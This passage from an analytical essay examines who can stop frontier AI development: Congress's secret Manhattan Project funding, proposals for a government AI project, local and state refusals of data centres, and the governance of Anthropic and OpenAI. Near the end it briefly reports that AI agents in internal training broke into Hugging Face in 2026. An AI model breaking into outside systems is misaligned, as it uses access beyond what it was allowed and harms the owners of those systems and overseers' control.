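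All of these votes depended on members knowing what they were paying for. Almost nobody in Congress knew that the money for the Manhattan Project was for an atomic bomb. The Army paid for the project at first from funds that Congress had left to the president's discretion, and later from large military accounts with uninformative names.

In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, finally told the Speaker of the House and the House leaders of both parties about the Manhattan Project. They agreed to get its funding approved without explaining it to other members. A few senators learned of it later that year. Stimson had already persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, not to investigate the project's factories. Truman became vice-president without learning what they were for, and officials briefed him only after President Roosevelt died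 in April 1945.

Congress had its budget vote, but only a handful of members could have used it to refuse to fund the bomb. All of them wanted what the president wanted, so by Tsebelis's reasoning they added no constraint.

It would be hard to hide a programme today the way the Manhattan Project was hidden. During the war the federal government was spending more than 40% of GDP, mostly on the war itself, so the atomic bomb took only about 1% of the budget even in its peak year. An AI programme on the scale of NASA at its height would cost about a quarter of what the country now spends on defence, and every member of Congress would notice that. They might still not know what the programme was training, because only certain members and their staff may see the details of classified programmes.

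### A government AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, its first recommendation. Berg and Ho define such a project as one that the government starts, that pools private chips, and that spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They assume ample political support, so their estimate of how large a model the project could train doesn't show whether Congress could stop it.

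Two of Berg and Ho's suggestions would make it less effective for Congress to refuse funding. The first is to pool existing chips, which they estimate would give the largest project four or five times as much computing without anyone buying more. The second is to get power equipment quickly by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. Berg and Ho think the act would even allow officials to requisition electricity from nearby power plants. That is doubtful, since Congress let the act's requisitioning powers lapse in 1953. But a president who can use chips that companies have already bought needs less new money from Congress, so a refusal would be less of an obstacle.

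The best-known forecast of a government AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have one by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government, or on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. He argues that startups can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world.

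Aschenbrenner's case for government control rests on institutions that have long restrained the armed forces, such as courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. These govern how officials may use a weapon the country already has. They don't give anyone a chance to decide against building it, and he isn't looking for one, because he considers the project inevitable.

He does think Congress would probably have to take part, partly as a check and partly because the project would need trillions of dollars. He adds that the secrecy of the Manhattan Project "probably" shouldn't happen again, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The Senate could then reject a nominee, but it would not vote on training runs. Presidents can also keep acting officials in many jobs for months without Senate confirmation.

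The argument about money has weakened since he made it, because companies are already paying for the build-out. If the government took charge through contracts, it could direct frontier AI while asking Congress for only a small part of the cost. Such a project could combine the Manhattan Project's secrecy with private finance, and the public would have less power to refuse it than it had over the Super Collider. The classified facility that Sitaraman and Pascal want for a public laboratory would also be hard to monitor, since the press couldn't enter and most members of Congress wouldn't.

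Congress's control over funding is also slow. Aschenbrenner imagines officials having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, just as they learn that China has stolen the current model. Congress votes on funding once a year, and it took more than a year to cancel a collider after the House had turned against it. Lawmakers could put conditions in the funding law beforehand, such as a ban on spending money on a run until an independent evaluator approves it. This would be a form of model approval, and Congress could apply the same requirement to private laboratories through an ordinary law.

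### A public data centre in Ypsilanti Township

Federal facilities are generally exempt from local zoning, and a state university can be too. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, plan a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township, near Detroit. It would draw 50 megawatts at first and perhaps 100 later. The university says it is a research computing centre, different from a commercial data centre. Los Alamos has confirmed that it would use the site for nuclear weapons research, which the university describes as keeping the existing stockpile safe and reliable without test explosions.

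Giella (2026) reports in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* that the university is exempt from the township's zoning rules and pays no property tax. Ypsilanti Township acknowledges both points in its *Data Center Information*. The township's board has voted unanimously against Los Alamos putting a nuclear research facility anywhere in the township, but the resolution cannot stop the project. A private company with the same plans would have needed zoning that allowed them. The site's light-industrial zoning might not have been enough, because township officials say it doesn't cover data centres.

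The exemption comes from the Michigan constitution, which makes the state's public universities self-governing. Its scope is debatable. Eric Lupher, who heads the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, says in Government Technology's *Michigan Revisits University Land Rights Over UM Data Center* that this independence mainly concerns degrees and teaching. Universities already obey state laws on food safety and employment, and he sees no reason a state law couldn't cover their use of land. In June, Democrats in the state House introduced bills to end the exemption, along with a constitutional amendment that would need approval from two-thirds of both chambers and then a statewide vote.

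The university's eight regents, who are elected by Michigan's voters, can refuse the project. On 19 November they approved $785 million of construction spending by seven votes to one. Paul Brown, who voted no, had said in August that the university was forcing the project on residents in a way that "looks like environmental racism". But the regents answer to the whole state, and the people of one township are a small minority of it.

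Legislators control surprisingly little of the money. By the University of Michigan's account, it will come from four sources:

| Source | Amount | Share | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing that the university arranges | $630 million | 50% | Regents and lenders |
| Los Alamos | $300 million | 24% | Congress or federal officials |
| The university's own funds | $220 million | 18% | Regents |
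| State grant | $100 million | 8% | State legislature |

The regents thus have the first say over more than two-thirds of the cost. The appropriations committees of the state House and Senate approved the grant in December 2024, before the university had chosen a site. A year later, Jimmie Wilson, a local representative, introduced a bill to take the money back. Losing the grant would be a setback, but the university could probably borrow a little more.

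Congress has a stronger position, although it isn't clear that anyone has asked it for money yet. The university is counting on $300 million from Los Alamos, but the laboratory told Newsweek that it owes the university nothing under their current agreement and that its parent agency's budget plans for future years don't include the classified part of the centre. If the federal money needs a new appropriation, members who object to the project could try to block it, though the funding would probably be part of a much larger bill, as the collider's was.

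The township has no zoning veto, so it has tried to stop the data centre by restricting utilities. In April the local water utility, at the township's request, stopped approving water and sewer connections for data centres for 12 months. The university called the pause discriminatory and threatened to sue, according to 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*. In August the township added a six-month moratorium on major electrical infrastructure, which the centre would need for its own substation. Unless officials renew them, the electrical moratorium will end in February 2027 and the water and sewer pause in April 2027, months before the university plans to start building. Township officials now say they will go to court.

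## Whether local and state approvals can stop AI data centres

Ypsilanti Township can't use its zoning rules against a public university, but most AI data centres are private and need local consent. In 2026, officials and voters refused it more often than in any earlier year. The organisations that count these refusals value the refused projects at hundreds of billions of dollars. But developers announce far more data centres than they build, so refusing a project doesn't always reduce how much computing gets built.

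### Who counts the refusals

Most news reports use figures from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs. Its staff collect cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, its report on the two years to March 2025, counts a project as blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it because of opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

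The two-year total included $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones, but local governments had already approved some of the projects counted as delayed. The Fort Worth city council had approved zoning for a $750 million campus against the advice of its zoning commission, and Powhatan County in Virginia had approved a $3 billion campus by three votes to two.

The headline totals for 2026 combine the two categories. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* covers the winter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the spring figures. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) summarises the latest quarter's numbers from Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct. Relae counts only projects that community opposition stopped.

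| Period | Projects | Announced value | What the count includes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | – | $64 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed | Fortune |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
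| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped (Relae's count) | McLaren |

Relae's count of sixteen projects in the last row is more than double the seven it counted in the same quarter of 2025, so the row does not show a collapse in opposition. Local governments stopped eleven of the sixteen, seven by formal denial and four by zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* found just over 20 cancellations between January and mid-May 2026, so most of the 75 projects Data Center Watch counted for the first quarter were probably only delayed.

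The dollar values are rough. Carbon Direct could find no public price for 11 of the 46 projects on its list. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean billion, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion. Data Center Watch and Relae also gain if opposition looks serious, because Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports and Relae advises developers on how to avoid such fights.

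### One campus, two refusals

The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report was a $14 billion plan by the developer Tract near Phoenix, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. In August it announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so the first plan stayed in the blocked total and made up more than three-quarters of it. If residents had defeated the second plan too, the total would have included $28 billion for what was really one campus.

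If a developer seeks approval in three counties but plans to build in only one, two refusals can add two projects to a count of blocked projects even though the data centre still opens.

TechSpot reports that projects contested in the spring made up more than half of the large developments Data Center Watch had begun tracking in those months. The share of all new data centres that residents opposed may be lower, because researchers who rely on petitions and headlines are less likely to find projects that nobody objects to.

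### How the sums compare with total spending

Fortune reports that Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expects capital spending by six large American companies to reach $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Fortune estimates that the blocked projects equal between 8% and 20% of one year's spending. The $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first half of 2026 would be about 25% of the 2026 forecast.

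These percentages overstate the size of the refusals. A developer would spend the announced price of a campus over several years, if it ever raised the money, while the $785 billion is one year's spending by companies that mostly have the money. Many of the projects in the $198 billion were also only delayed.

Electricity demand is a better measure of what opponents stopped. The 25 projects they stopped in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). S&P Global expects American data centres' demand for utility power to rise by about 18 gigawatts (28%) in 2026, to 82.3 gigawatts. The stopped projects' demand equals about a quarter of that growth, which is a large share if developers would otherwise have built all 25 and did not build them elsewhere.

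### The November ballot

In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in ten states decided nearly 40 local measures on data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against data centres. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions. Ruddock, who counts thirteen states with a vote, reports that ten Ohio cities and villages voted to restrict large data centres in their charters, several by more than 70%.

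Unlike a zoning board, voters can reject a data centre for any reason, including noise or what AI may do to jobs, and they don't have to state one. In that respect, local ballot measures are the closest local equivalent to Congress's power over funding, though a town can vote only on its own land.

Many of these towns acted before any developer applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists examples. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031, citing its water supply.

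Votes also tend to come too late for the project that provoked them. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to require a referendum before the city gives tax breaks to large projects. The vote doesn't affect the $15 billion data centre for Oracle and OpenAI that prompted it, according to The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*. A week before that article appeared, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all four council members up for election after they approved a $6 billion plan. Elections have sometimes come soon enough to stop a project. In 2023 the voters of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month.

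### What happened in New York, Maine and Texas

New York has the first statewide moratorium on data centres. The order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July pauses only those environmental permits that state officials have discretion to refuse, and only for data centres able to use at least 50 megawatts. It exempts those mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education, and it has no fixed end date, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Developers can carry on if officials had declared their applications complete before she signed (PoliticsNY, *New York pauses permits for largest data centers*, 2026). The order is therefore narrower than the ban on building any large data centre for up to a year that an Associated Press report in Newsday describes.

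The legislature had passed a stricter bill that would have set a 20-megawatt threshold and required a local public hearing before any future permit. Even so, the order covers a state where developers want to build. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres and other large users waiting for a grid connection in May 2026.

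Maine's legislature passed a data centre moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, according to the legislative record on LegiScan's *ME LD307*. Five days later the House voted 72 to 65 to override her, 20 votes short of two-thirds, and the bill died. Other accounts differ. The New Republic wrote that the legislature had passed a moratorium, which was true in April, while Fortune still had the bill on the governor's desk in the middle of May. Data Center Watch says that Maine came "within one House vote" of a ban.

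Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" but wanted an exception for one project, at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mills vetoes Maine data center ban* (2026). O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*, reports emails in which the project's developer asked local people for letters of support to give her cover for the veto. The developer's sympathetic case thus helped defeat a statewide moratorium.

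Senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted the moratorium bill, which would run until November 2027 (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). It would need two-thirds of both chambers to take effect immediately. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. Eight Maine towns voted for their own bans in November, and North Berwick's is permanent (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*).

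Very little computing depends on the outcome in Maine. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that developers had less than 5 megawatts there that looked likely to be built. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centres with satellite images and local filings and sells its forecasts to investors.

Texas matters far more. A few weeks after New York's order, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals of new grid connections for data centres until regulators had audited the projects' power, water, taxes and ownership. In April the state's main grid operator was considering requests for more than 410 gigawatts, compared with a record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for at least 87% of the requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts of data-centre demand as phantom, which leaves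 roughly 46 gigawatts of serious projects. A long pause in Texas could hold back more computing than all the county moratoria combined. But an audit that only weeds out speculators might help serious developers connect sooner.

### Georgia's utility commission

A utility commission approves a power company's prices and new plants, so it can refuse the supply that a data centre needs. Georgia, where developers are building data centres on a large scale, elects its five commissioners. Democrats won two of the seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026, giving them control for the first time since 1996. Ruddock attributes the 2025 wins to anger about electricity bills.

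The new majority can turn down future gas plants, or make data centres pay for them instead of households. It will have less power over what its predecessors approved, because a commission that wants to reverse an approval has to deal with contracts and half-built plants. In December 2025, shortly before the first two Democrats took their seats, the commission let the state's largest power company add almost 10 gigawatts of supply, mostly for data centres.

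Utility commissions elsewhere have mostly approved power projects for AI data centres. Louisiana's regulators approved three gas plants, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, for Meta's Hyperion campus, and Meta plans to fund seven more, totalling 5.2 gigawatts. Commissions usually focus on who will pay, and a company as rich as Meta can offer to cover the full cost. That protects other customers but also removes the commission's main reason to refuse.

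### How developers get round a refusal

A developer can get a head start by keeping the project quiet through confidentiality agreements with local officials, but this can backfire. Carbon Direct studied seven disputes in depth and found that confidentiality agreements, private talks and shell companies that hid the eventual user provoked faster and more lasting opposition than any worry about water or power. Some states have begun to restrict such agreements.

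If opposition grows anyway, the developer can move. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe how experienced companies hold land in several places and withdraw before a vote they expect to lose, so that opponents don't get a formal rejection that other counties can cite. The companies then go to a friendlier county, submit a smaller design, or choose old industrial land that needs fewer approvals. DC Blox withdrew its proposal for a $500 million data centre near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. Three months later it proposed a smaller one on a part of the same property that didn't need rezoning.

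#### Suing the township in Saline

A refusal can also lead to a lawsuit. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for Oracle's campus. (Fortune wrongly reports that residents voted.) Within days the developer and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. Michigan law doesn't let a local government entirely ban a lawful use of land if there is a demonstrated need for it and a suitable place to put it.

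Defending the case might have cost more than such a small township could afford, and it settled in October. The developer got permission to build, accepted limits on noise and water use, and promised about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. In December the state's utility commission approved the power contracts without a full hearing. Construction began within months of the original refusal.

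The township's board had more to bargain with because it refused the plan instead of approving it at the start, but it couldn't maintain its refusal. Pennsylvania's courts apply a similar rule against total bans, so a township there can choose where data centres go but would struggle to keep them out altogether. Some of the bans voters passed in November may face the same kind of lawsuit.

#### Gas turbines in Memphis

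Developers want to avoid waiting for the grid more than any other delay. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre. Using an existing building let it avoid much of the construction and many of the construction approvals. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers.

Turbines of that size normally need an air permit before they run. County health officials treated these as temporary equipment, which they said could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, showed 35 turbines on the site. That July the county issued a permit for 15. By then the data centre had been training models for about a year.

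The public could comment on the permit when the plant was already running. Refusing the permit would have meant shutting down a working business, which officials find much harder than rejecting a proposed one. For its next data centre in the city, xAI put turbines over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different agency decides on permits.

#### When the same approach failed in New Mexico

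Generating power on site doesn't always let a developer avoid state review. Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in southern New Mexico, part of the Stargate venture, was to run on its own gas turbines. The applicants divided the turbines into two power stations and sought a permit for each with emissions just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules begin. State officials calculated that one station could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other up to 388. They ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments.

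In April 2026 Oracle gave up the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state land office had refused to let it cross state land. In May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission opened a full review and asked for routes that avoided that land. The pipeline company answered that no workable route existed. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

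This is the best example of state officials holding up a well-funded AI project, and it took several of them to do it. Their refusal may not be final, because in 2021 the Supreme Court held that a company with federal approval for a gas pipeline can take state-owned land to build it.

#### Going over the county's head

Developers can also turn to a higher level of government. West Virginia overrides its counties, and in July 2025 the federal Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Politicians in other states may now find it harder to follow West Virginia, because overriding local refusals would anger voters in both parties. By Carbon Direct's count, about two-thirds of the investment that opponents have stopped was in counties that voted for Donald Trump.

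### Less computing, or computing somewhere else

In the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for data centres that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5%. Yet Data Center Watch recorded its worst quarter ever in those months. Knuhtsen and colleagues explain that the proposals opponents defeat mostly have no financing, equipment or grid connection, so suppliers lose no orders when those projects are stopped.

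Others expect far more disruption. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a February estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who have better data but also sell it, reply that Sightline took unrealistic announcements at face value. They say their satellite images show the two largest hyperscalers alone building more than the 5 gigawatts that Sightline found under construction in the whole country.

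SemiAnalysis doesn't discuss that most of the data centres in its evidence, which are due to open in 2026, were approved long before this year's refusals. By its own account, opening a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. If local refusals are going to reduce the amount of computing, the effect should therefore appear around 2028 or later. SemiAnalysis expects a surplus of proposals then too, since developers across the country have asked for more than a terawatt of grid connections. But a proposal doesn't guarantee that a site will get power.

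Whether refusing a data centre reduces computing depends on whether chips or sites with power are scarcer. Moody's thinks semiconductor shortages are a tighter limit in the near term than local opposition. While that is so, a company that loses a site can install its chips elsewhere, perhaps a few months late. If sites with power became scarcer than chips, each refusal would leave some chips idle. New York's order and Texas's audit could make such sites scarcer because they cover whole grids, but a moratorium in a county where nobody planned to build would not.

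Spending figures suggest that sites aren't yet the main limit. The four largest hyperscalers' spending plans for 2026 rose by about $100 billion between February and October. Not all of that increase is for extra computing, because some of it covers more expensive memory chips, whose prices Moody's expected to rise by more than 50% in the first quarter. A database of planned American data centres almost tripled in size between March and August, according to Construction Dive. But the number of operating data centres in it more than doubled over the same period, faster than anyone could have built them, so much of the growth must come from better records.

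On present evidence, local and state approvals mostly change where companies build data centres, what they pay the neighbours, and sometimes when the sites open. They have delayed at least one very large campus, perhaps by two years, but haven't measurably reduced the total amount built. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats now support, would close most of the ways companies can get round a refusal within the United States. It would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and companies could still build abroad.

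### What officials can object to

Communities refuse data centres for much the same reasons everywhere. Opponents of a $1.5 billion project in Peculiar, Missouri, complained about its appearance, noise and effect on property values, and the city removed data centres from its zoning code. In Chesterton, Indiana, residents also worried about air, water and wildlife. Carbon Direct's list of grievances includes electricity bills, the loss of farmland and secrecy, but none of the projects it covers was stopped over what an AI model might do.

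Brookings argues that these fights reflect a wider unease about AI, and polling makes that plausible. Gallup found that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant, a difference that is hard to explain by noise alone. But zoning law probably doesn't let a council act on that unease, so a developer who fixes the noise and pays for the electricity has met the objections the council can act on.

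New York's study will cover the grid, water, air quality and the communities that host data centres. When it is finished, the state will have new rules for the buildings, and companies that follow those rules will be able to train any model in them.

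## Whether investors, boards and charters can say no

Once a company has a site and a power supply, it decides which models to train there. Any of its shareholders, directors, lenders or managers might refuse, and some laboratories have created special bodies in their charters partly to do so. Anthropic's design is the most elaborate, and its details became public when the company filed to sell shares in October 2026.

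### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Who has it | Share of profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
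| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which has the only share | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | "Certain limited matters" |

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In a listed company, owning $2 million of shares is enough to sue, or about 22,500 Anthropic shares at the closing price on 20 November. A lawsuit would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision in which they had no personal interest,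 unless no sensible person would have approved it.

### What ordinary shareholders can block

If a shareholder proposed that Anthropic cancel its next large training run and every Class A shareholder voted in favour, the founders would defeat the proposal by 50.1% to 49.9% with their single Class F share.

The real margin would be wider, because the founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion altogether. He also reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and that neither company's shares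 carry votes. Class A therefore makes up at most about 67% of the stock, or 11.4 billion shares. The founders own about 15% of those, which adds 7 points to their 50.1%. If they voted together, they would win by about 57% to 43%.

Ordinary shareholders can't choose the board either. The founders control the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four.

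Outside shareholders would have power in a few situations. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so whichever side wins among ordinary shareholders wins overall. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, but slowly, because the board would split into three groups with three-year terms, as Reuters explains in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust would still choose most of the board.

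Delaware law also gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would make their shares worse. The founders' 15% would count in that vote, so about 59% of the other Class A shares would have to oppose a change to guarantee that it fails. The vote protects the terms of the investment but gives shareholders no say over models.

Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares to other investors, but Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised. The company expects to net about $117 billion from its November share sales, well above the $70.7 billion it owes in the year to September 2027. Investors' next good chance to refuse it money will come when it needs to raise more.

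Few buyers seem to mind unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, so investors who care about returns have little reason to insist on votes.

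Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, observes that this arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster profits, an effect that critics of private finance might welcome. The 50.1% prevents shareholders from forcing the company either to cancel a training run or to resume one, so whether it protects the public depends on what the founders want.

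### The trust that elects the majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body best placed to overrule the founders because it can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a board majority can dismiss the chief executive or cancel a training run. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, though one place is vacant. The current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security analyst Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

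The trustees can't cancel a training run because they have no authority over strategy or daily management under the prospectus. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats alone, one short of a majority.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq usually expects that committee to be independent of management, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. She can't veto a trustee, but management will know in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint.

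The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a failsafe for investors that let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

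The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders had no extra votes then. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* adds that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. The founders now have 50.1% of the general vote, so they can stop other shareholders from assembling even a simple majority against the trust. Investors have therefore probably lost their failsafe. Mowshowitz's reading is that the founders now have a failsafe of their own, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

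The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public record of it removing a director or reversing a management decision.

### Suppliers who own shares

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, but they have no general voting rights. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed. Five of the seven sell chips or computing to Anthropic.

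Suppliers' influence over Anthropic comes from contracts. Google has promised Anthropic another $10 billion of financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and the chip maker AMD will provide up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and installs its chips. Broadcom can lend Anthropic money for the rent on computing equipment that Broadcom itself supplies. A supplier that withheld chips would hurt Anthropic much more quickly than a shareholder who sold their stock. But Zinner rightly cautions that having these rights doesn't prove any supplier has used them to pressure the company, and a supplier earns more when its customer trains more.

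### Five days at OpenAI

Since 2019 a nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's business, and its board had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the other two from their posts, Sam Altman as chief executive and Greg Brockman as chairman. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

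Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and on Monday Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of some of their shares valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman had his job back by Wednesday. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new board.

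A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024, confirmed that the board had acted within its legal powers but found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the speed of development. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if directors stopped a dangerous model and could explain why. They might keep more of the staff on their side, but they would still need enough people to run the company afterwards, and in 2023 the staff had somewhere else to go.

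Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty. If its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, most employees might side with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, but Anthropic's founders and employees could use their votes instead, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. Investors had a strong interest in changing the structure, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made part of a later investment depend on such a change.

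Two public officials could stand in the way. A state's attorney general supervises its charities and can sue to prevent a misuse of their assets. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed to satisfy both states. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The restructuring went ahead that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27%. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she would not object:

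- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings.
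- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who were not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's committee has a clearer power over models than Anthropic's trust does, because it can halt a release without first replacing any directors. Its explicit power covers releases, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in internal training and evaluation. OpenAI hasn't announced any release that the committee halted.

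The Foundation and the company also share most of their directors. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, argued in an interview with Fortune (2026) that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. According to the article, Altman chose the current board himself. By Tsebelis's reasoning, a Foundation board made up mostly of the company's own directors adds very little constraint. The attorneys general required only two outsiders, too few to outvote the rest.

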